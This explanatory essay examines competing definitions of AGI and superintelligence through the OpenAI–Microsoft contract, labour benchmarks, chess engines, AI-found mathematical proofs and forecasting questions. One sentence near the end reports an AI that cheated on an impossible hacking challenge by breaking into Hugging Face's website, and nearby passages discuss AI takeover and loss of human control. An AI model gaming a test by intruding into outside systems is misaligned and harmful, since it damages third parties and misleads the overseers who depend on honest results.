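"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to steer at every step, such as the chatbots of 2023. It is unclear whether the agents of late 2026 qualify, since the charter sets no minimum level of autonomy and nearly all human employees have some supervision too.

"Outperform" means more than parity, but the charter doesn't name a comparison group, and a system could beat the median bookkeeper but lose to the best one. It is also unclear whether worse but much cheaper work would count. People who repeat the definition often change it. Fortune (2025), for example, describes a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human", which lowers the standard to parity and leaves out physical work. OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits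 both work and autonomy.

The plural "systems" allows a reading that OpenAI probably didn't intend. Ten thousand programs, each built for a single occupation, could together outperform humans at most work, even though none of them could learn another's job and nobody would call any of them generally intelligent.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass his "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, as quoted by the Foresight Institute. Nilsson's lecture slides list jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms and helping a roofer as well as programming computers, so the test covers physical work. Unlike OpenAI's definition, it doesn't require machines to outperform people. Nilsson also wanted to track progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do, which avoids having to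 decide when that fraction becomes "most". But the result can still depend on how the tester counts jobs.

### "Most" by which count?

Imagine an economy of 100 workers in ten occupations, in which AI outperforms the workers in four.

| Occupation | Kind of work | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | AI outperforms them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | desk | 12 | $40,000 | $480,000 | yes |
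| Bookkeeper | desk | 8 | $50,000 | $400,000 | yes |
| Insurance clerk | desk | 8 | $40,000 | $320,000 | yes |
| Translator | desk | 2 | $60,000 | $120,000 | yes |
| Manager | desk | 10 | $140,000 | $1,400,000 | no |
| Lawyer | desk | 4 | $145,000 | $580,000 | no |
| Nurse | physical | 12 | $80,000 | $960,000 | no |
| Builder | physical | 14 | $55,000 | $770,000 | no |
| Cook | physical | 14 | $35,000 | $490,000 | no |
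| Cleaner | physical | 16 | $30,000 | $480,000 | no |

If only desk work counts, AI outperforms humans in 30 of 44 jobs, or 68%, which is most of them. But those 30 jobs account for only 40% of desk workers' pay, so AI doesn't meet the definition when work is measured by pay. If physical work counts too, AI outperforms humans in 30% of jobs, which account for 22% of pay, so it doesn't meet the definition by either measure.

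Counting physical work can also help AI meet the definition. If robots learned to outperform builders, cooks and cleaners, AI would then be better than humans at 74% of all jobs, accounting for 51% of all pay, so it would meet the definition by either measure. It would still fall short if only the value of desk work counted, because its performance at that work would not have changed.

Another problem with measuring by pay is that machines themselves affect pay. If cheap AI halved the pay of the four desk occupations it had mastered, their share of desk workers' pay would fall from 40% to 25%, and AI would seem further from AGI without having got worse at anything. A tester can avoid this by fixing the jobs and pay at a certain date, but then a machine could master every job on an old list and be useless at the jobs people moved into afterwards. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote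 Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took next. They expect that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without special preparation for the test, would have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared.

Jobs also consist of many tasks. Suppose AI outperformed people at 80% of the tasks in every occupation but could not do the other 20%. It would outperform them at most work if work is counted by tasks, but it could not take over any job completely.

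### The contract with Microsoft

For several years a great deal of money depended on this definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research (quoted in Willison). The contract between the two companies became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) report for The Verge that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The singular "system" means that one system must meet the definition alone, which the charter's plural "systems" left unclear.

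According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's website stated in late 2023 that the company's six-member board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific question was unusual, but that he saw no legal obstacle. But OpenAI stood to gain from the answer. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and, according to Fortune, reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

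A 2023 agreement included a financial condition that would have made it much harder to declare AGI early. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. The Decoder describes this condition as an addition to the work-based definition, not a replacement for it, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a similar target, a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

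The profit condition protected investors, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A product can be very profitable without being intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues' example of the iPhone shows, and a very general system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The condition was also hard to verify, because an auditor can check the profits a company has made but not the profits its systems could make.

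In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. A statement from OpenAI (2025) lists what still depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

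Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. The statement named neither the experts nor the evidence they would consider.

In February 2026 a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they apparently stopped mattering. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, or what happens to Microsoft's rights to research methods. Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone, which is by far the most natural reading. In the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles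 that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). When OpenAI's leaders spoke of GPT-6 Astra as AGI in September, the term no longer affected what the company owed Microsoft.

The companies tried a board, a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates. This suggests that the charter's definition was too vague for a contract involving so much money. The definition may still be useful for other purposes, because a researcher can report results for several ways of counting, while a contract needs one answer that two companies with opposite interests will both accept.

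### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid work from beginning to end. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the freelancing platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere, discarded unsuitable ones and kept 240, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

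An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that its work fulfils the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce a design that no client would accept.

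In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the professionals had charged for the projects each agent completed. As a share of the roughly $144,000 total, these sums were lower than the agents' success rates.

| Agent, October 2025 | Share of projects completed | Share of total project value |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
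| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Counting jobs and counting their value give different results in real data too. The agents tended to complete the cheaper projects, and Grok 4 completed as many projects as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but earned a third less.

Many of the failures were crude. Agents delivered files that would not open, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next. They often could not check their own work when that meant watching, listening or playing a game. They did better at separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

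Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table. Agents can't have improved this much just by fixing corrupt files, because Mazeika and colleagues found that problem in only 17.6% of the work they examined in 2025.

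Even so, 41.3% is less than half, and the score counts ties as successes, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform people. Suppose a second freelancer is exactly as good as the first. If a share $t$ of the comparisons end in a tie, the second freelancer wins half of the rest and scores

$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

Because ties count toward the score, a system that wins as many comparisons as it loses scores 50% if there are no ties and 60% if a fifth of the comparisons are ties. A system therefore has to score more than 50%, and perhaps a good deal more, to outperform the professionals overall. It doesn't have to score close to 100%, which even another excellent freelancer would be unlikely to do.

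High scores may also be less reliable than low ones. The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to notice that a video is far too short, but perhaps not to find a mistake in an architect's plans. In 2025 the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. They suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

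### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, takes a different approach to "economically valuable" and chooses occupations by their share of the American economy. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the country's gross domestic product. Within each sector, it selects the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance, can be done on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

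Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They spent over an hour on each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because the models had recognizable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

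The best model of October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was more accurate but lost many comparisons because of poor formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues raised its success rate by five percentage points by telling it to check its layout in images of the finished pages and making other small changes to the instructions.

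In the same month, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time on the test of freelance projects, and the best model succeeded 47.6% of the time on GDPval. Part of the gap arises because the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, and many required video, sound or 3D models, whereas AI was already good at text and spreadsheets. Mazeika and colleagues add that GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. In their view, a good score shows that AI can help professionals a great deal, but not that it can complete whole projects. The two results are compatible, and they show that a claim about "work" depends heavily on whether it refers to tasks or to entire projects.

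### The work that neither test includes

GDPval deliberately excludes manual labour, as well as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. Its instructions contain everything the model needs to know, whereas in most offices, finding out what needs doing is part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some context.

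The Remote Labor Index excludes even more, keeping only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. One person had to be able to do each project alone, from a written brief, and deliver it as a file that the judges could open in a web browser. This rules out tutoring, which involves talking to the client, and project management, which requires a team. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

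Some of these exclusions make AI look worse than it is. The index leaves out back-end development, the programming that users of a website never see, and AI agents are particularly good at programming. But leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably makes AI look better, because an agent never has to persuade an angry client or notice that a colleague has misunderstood something. The larger problem is that clients only give freelancers projects that can be separated from the rest of their business, which excludes work such as running a hospital ward or a factory. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than humans at the kinds of work they left out.

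By this definition, the chatbots of 2023 and 2025 were not AGI. On the available evidence, the systems of late 2026 aren't either, since the best of them completes fewer than half of the projects in a sample that excludes physical work. Someone could reasonably say that the 2026 systems qualify if they limit the definition to tasks at a computer, count matching human performance as success, and allow a person to explain each task fully.

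### Ability and employment

Both tests measure what AI could do if someone gave it the work, not how much work employers give it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Most of this use involves people using AI as a tool rather than AI working autonomously.

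Employment has changed less than the test scores. Customer support should be among the first occupations to disappear, because it consists largely of conversations that companies can route to a chatbot. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that the number of call centre jobs worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. Yet *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an industry association's figure that contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

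Patwardhan and colleagues argue that figures like these lag behind what AI can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and ways of working had to change first. They prefer to test ability directly. The charter's wording supports this approach, since it requires systems to outperform humans, not to be hired. If systems had to be hired to count as AGI, a law that reserved legal work for human lawyers could stop a system from qualifying without changing the system itself.

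Counting employment would cause errors in both directions. A company may replace its support staff with a chatbot that does worse work but costs almost nothing. People may also keep jobs that a machine could do better. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the lawyer earns more from an hour of legal work than they would save by doing an hour of typing themselves. If computing power is scarce, companies may similarly reserve AI for the most profitable work and keep paying people to do the rest.

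But employers' reluctance to use AI can also be evidence that it lacks abilities the job requires. Managers may hold back because an agent fails at parts of the job that no test includes, such as remembering what a client said last month or admitting a mistake before it becomes expensive. Benchmark results therefore can't show whether a firm is right to decline to use AI.

Mazeika and colleagues use a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if clients bought each one from the cheapest provider, human or AI, that could do it acceptably. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. It completes a third of the projects, but the total bill falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. Unlike the success rate, autoflation takes the price of AI into account, and it doesn't depend on whether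 clients have switched to AI. It still covers only work that fits into a brief and a folder of files.

Nilsson's test suggests covering the rest by giving an agent the whole job. An employer could put agents and new employees in the same jobs for six months, with the same managers, colleagues and clients, and compare the results. Anthropic's office shop was an early trial of this kind, although it had no human shopkeeper for comparison. Running such trials in enough occupations to establish the "most" in OpenAI's definition would be slow and expensive, and the agents would probably be out of date before the trials ended.

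## Better than every human: chess, mathematics and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms humans at most paid work. The most demanding reading of "generally intelligent" requires AI to be so clearly smarter than any human, at nearly everything, that nobody disputes it any more. In chess, machines went from weak play to undisputed superiority over humans in about forty years.

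### How chess programs overtook people

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, although he lost one game to the program Chess 4.7. In 1988 the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. The next year it beat Levy 4–0 but lost both its games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

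Even then the best humans could still compete with the best programs. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz in 2006, and since then leading players have mostly stopped playing engines on equal terms.

Chess ratings show how much the gap has grown. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the opponent's, the higher-rated player should score on average

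$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Deep Blue's 3½ points from six games correspond to a lead of about 58 points, and six games are too few to measure such a small lead. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached, is 2882. Today's best engines are rated at around 3600, though the comparison is rough because engines earn those ratings against one another. At a gap of 700 points, the human should score 1.7%, or one draw in about 29 games.

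The date when chess programs reached "human level" depends on which human you compare them with. They could beat casual players by the late 1960s, Levy by 1989, the world champion in 1997 and practically everyone by the late 2000s. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to make this point about AI in general, and it does seem to carry over. Nothing about the human range stopped the programs from improving steadily through it and beyond it.

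Other features of chess don't carry over to general intelligence. A chess player has a single rating, but general ability has no agreed scale, and a system with uneven abilities passes humans in different skills at different times. Machines passed us at arithmetic generations ago and may take years more to pass us at running a business. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result after a few hours, so a program can practise against itself millions of times.

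In chess, too, groups do little better than the best individual. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A machine that can beat the best individual at chess can therefore probably beat everyone combined. The same reasoning doesn't apply to building aircraft, which no individual can do alone.

### Which humans does it have to beat?

"Better than any human" can mean that an AI beats each person overall, or that it beats the best person in each field. These made-up scores show the difference.

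| | Mathematics | Medicine | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Mathematician | 95 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Doctor | 40 | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| Diplomat | 30 | 45 | 90 | 55 |

The AI has a much better average than any of the three people, yet it loses to a specialist in every field. Together, the three people can score 95, 95 and 90, so an organisation that hires well is much harder to outperform than any of its members. To match it, an AI must at least equal the best person in each field. It may also need many copies of itself, because a large firm does thousands of things at once. Humanity as a whole is even harder to outperform, because it has billions of people and everything they have already built, though it has never worked as a single team.

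Definitions of very advanced AI differ in which of these opponents they compare it with. Yudkowsky and Soares define both superhuman AI and superintelligence on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and described "powerful AI" instead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

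| Term | Whom the AI must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | the most capable individuals | a wide range of hard tasks, with a few exceptions | clearly, but perhaps only mildly |
| Superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | individuals and real-world groups | every practically important domain | so far that humans can't compete |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | humans, without saying which | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
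| Powerful AI (Amodei) | a Nobel Prize winner | most relevant fields | smarter, and 10 to 100 times as fast |
| Superintelligence (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |

All five definitions require breadth as well as a high level of ability. Bostrom explains that the chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess. By contrast, a narrow system can reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' grid by beating all humans at one thing.

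Amodei's definition requires less of each copy than definitions of superintelligence do, because its standard is a human one, that of a Nobel Prize winner. But the AI he describes can also work alone for days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One copy would compete with an outstanding scientist, while all the copies together would compete with a large organisation or a nation. Anyone who compares AI with organisations therefore has to say whether "the AI" means one copy or all of them.

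The *Statement on Superintelligence* needs the most precise definition, because it proposes a ban and a regulator must be able to tell which systems are covered. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. "Essentially all" tasks could also let a developer argue that a system isn't superintelligent because it writes bad poetry. And a developer can't know for certain what a system will be able to do until after training it, when it may already meet the definition.

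### What AI proved in 2026

The claim that AI has passed every human is now most plausible in mathematics. The run of results began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known geometry problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Only one other of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, had been solved before (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Humans had already done a lot of work on such breakdowns. In 2013, for example, Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to be heading for one (Quanta Magazine).

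In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Within weeks, three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists have long used theories of this kind to describe every fundamental force except gravity, but they rely on approximations, and nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that mathematical physicists had done this for simpler theories. Few people worked on the harder case, because most physicists didn't know enough mathematics and most mathematicians didn't know enough physics.

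A committee of five experts checked the proof. Its chair was David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on these theories. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report that OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The result is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particles have a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

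On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ above 2,657,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

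There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula's estimate is off by about 38,000, well within the limit of 1.1 million. People had checked many such cases, but only a proof could cover all of them.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the right hypothesis, runs without errors, proves that exact statement and passes several independent checking programs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports running separate checks on all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

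### How much of it was Claude?

Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he began by steering Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The argument derives from one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier version of the problem, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI's October release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

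An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a staff member asking an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis that summer. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Three months later, with Alpöge's guidance, Claude succeeded. The guidance probably helped, but the model may also have improved in the meantime, and OpenAI's result was not yet available in August.

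Chess went through a similar stage. In 1998 Kasparov began promoting "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. For some years a strong player with a program could beat the program alone. Today's engines are so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. Mathematics may be going the same way. Most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises.

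### Is that better than all mathematicians?

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. But being the first to prove a theorem isn't enough to show that the prover has overtaken everyone else. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after more than three centuries of failed attempts, and nobody concluded that he was better than every other mathematician in every area of mathematics.

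A single success may also be lucky, or the problem may have been easier for machines than for people. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier AI proofs but not for this one, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign to watch for. That is a good answer to the charge of picking easy problems after the fact. The other results strengthen the evidence, since they come from several branches of mathematics and took only six months, and no human mathematician has ever matched them in so short a time.

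Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The objection about correctness is weak now that several independent programs have checked every step. The objection about understanding was fair when the association made it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but the first drafts relied on thirteen statements that the guide did not prove.

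Mathematicians want to learn something from proofs, and they also have to decide which questions are worth asking. The AI of late 2026 is probably better than any individual at finding proofs of statements someone else has written down. It is less clearly better at explaining proofs or choosing what to prove. By then, neither humans nor machines had solved P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

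One could even say that Alpöge and Claude did better on this problem than the rest of humanity combined, because mathematicians everywhere had been trying to solve it for 167 years. (Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but it was unfinished and had known problems.) The comparison is a little unfair, however, because Claude learned its mathematics from those same mathematicians.

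### Why mathematics doesn't establish breadth

Excelling in one field, however hard, does not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence. Williams raises the possibility that AI models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A model can practise mathematics almost without limit because a computer can check its proofs, but a computer cannot check how well a wedding was planned.

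Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks it leaves out very little that matters. In Mowshowitz, he says the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. How far that takes a system depends on how much useful work has a definite test. Computer code often does. A new drug does too, but the trial takes years and can harm people, so a model can't practise on a million trials. A wedding can be judged only by the guests' opinions. Success in mathematics is an early sign of breadth if good judgement in those areas comes from the same general ability as proofs, but if it has to come from practice in each area, the gap could last for a long time.

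The AI systems of late 2026 fall far short of the definition of superhuman AI, and the chatbots of 2023 and 2025 were even further from it. The best agent of late 2026 completes fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares put AI perhaps halfway between being clearly dumber than people and "It depends on what you ask the AI to do". AI has since largely reached the second description.

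### How AGI came to mean superintelligence

Goertzel and the other researchers who first used the term AGI distinguished it from superintelligence, though they expected it to lead there. According to Musser, they saw no reason to think that humans were the pinnacle of intelligence, so they expected machines to reach our level and then pass it. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

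AI systems are much better at some skills than others, so by the time a system matches people at its worst skill, it will be far above them at its best. The first AI that is at least human-level at everything will therefore be superhuman overall, even if its designers aimed only to match people. The AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't show this, because it gives no extra credit for ability beyond what full marks require.

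Speed blurs the distinction further. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. In his book, Bostrom calls an extreme version of this "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do everything a human can but much more quickly. For an employer, a machine that is as capable as one engineer but finishes a year's work in a week is already better than any engineer, and copying the machine has a similar effect.

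Another, less respectable reason is that as chatbots met one older standard after another, people who felt that something was still missing could keep denying that AGI had arrived only by asking for more. Raising the standard this way leaves English without a word for generality alone. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and someone who says it is years away may agree on what the models can do.

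### Does superintelligence matter more than human level?

Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "a more important distinction" than general intelligence because it affects whether people can keep control. People can usually correct a system that is only as clever as they are, because they outnumber it and can notice its mistakes. They might not get a second try against a system that no group can compete with, just as no committee of grandmasters can recover from a bad position against a modern chess engine. This risk does not depend on whether the system is better than the average adult at geography.

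A chess engine wins because everything that matters is on the board and both sides have the same pieces. Outside chess, people start with most of the resources, and being cleverer doesn't always help. Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments take time, so even a brilliant AI would have to wait for cells to grow, and that some information is not available. These limits make a sudden, total victory by an AI less certain. They are less reassuring over a longer period, because people may voluntarily hand over more and more of their resources to AI.

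After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky compared Anthropic to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, so 15% is not yet deadly, but reaching it takes most of the work of enrichment. The comparison is apt if the methods that worked in mathematics will work elsewhere, which nobody knows. Williams recalls that Bostrom's book used the Riemann hypothesis in an example where an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof needed nothing like that, which shows that the problem was easier than the story assumed, but it is little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

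AI can also be dangerous before it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think an AI could probably cause human extinction with less than superintelligence, and in their book's takeover scenario the AIs begin only slightly smarter than people. A ban on superintelligence would not have covered the weaker AI that 4gravitons mentions, which cheated on an impossible hacking challenge by breaking into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

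The benefits of AI don't require superintelligence either. AlphaFold works only on molecules, but biologists all over the world rely on its predictions. Amodei thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, even though each copy would be no more than brilliant by human standards.

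## Forecasting questions: how the wording moves the date

"When will AGI arrive?" has no single answer because AGI has so many definitions. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is of little use if people can't agree in 2030 whether it came true, so careful forecasters attach resolution criteria. These are conditions that a stranger could check from public evidence, without knowing what the question's writer meant. For a forecast of rain in a city, the criterion might be at least one millimetre in the airport's gauge by midnight. Anyone can read the gauge, but it may stay empty even when heavy rain falls elsewhere in the city.

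Reducing a forecasting question to a list of tests loses more of its intended meaning when the subject is general intelligence. A system can pass every test without having the breadth the question writer cared about, or have that breadth and never qualify because nobody gives it the tests. The writer also has to choose the tests years ahead, when it is hard to guess which ones will be easy for machines.

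### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts and earn scores for accuracy. Its older question on the subject is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. (The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots, now defunct, and no program ever won the silver.)
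2. It scores at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. In "Anna lent Maria a bicycle because she had missed the bus", "she" is Maria. If the sentence ends "because she had two", "she" is Anna.
3. It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
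4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four conditions:

1. The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose it.
2. Given written instructions and suitable robotic hardware, it assembles a detailed model car.
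3. On a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averages at least 90% and gets at least 75% in every subject.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems, of the difficulty common in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Both questions require a unified system, so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify. The system must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. The "weakly general" conditions are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, though by definition three quarters of students miss the required exam score. The "general" conditions only have to be possible for at least some humans. Matuschak thinks these harder conditions describe a weak superintelligence rather than AGI. Hardly anyone could score 90% across 57 subjects, but "superintelligence" still seems too strong, because a system could meet all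 four conditions and be very bad at running a shop.

### Which conditions are holding the questions up

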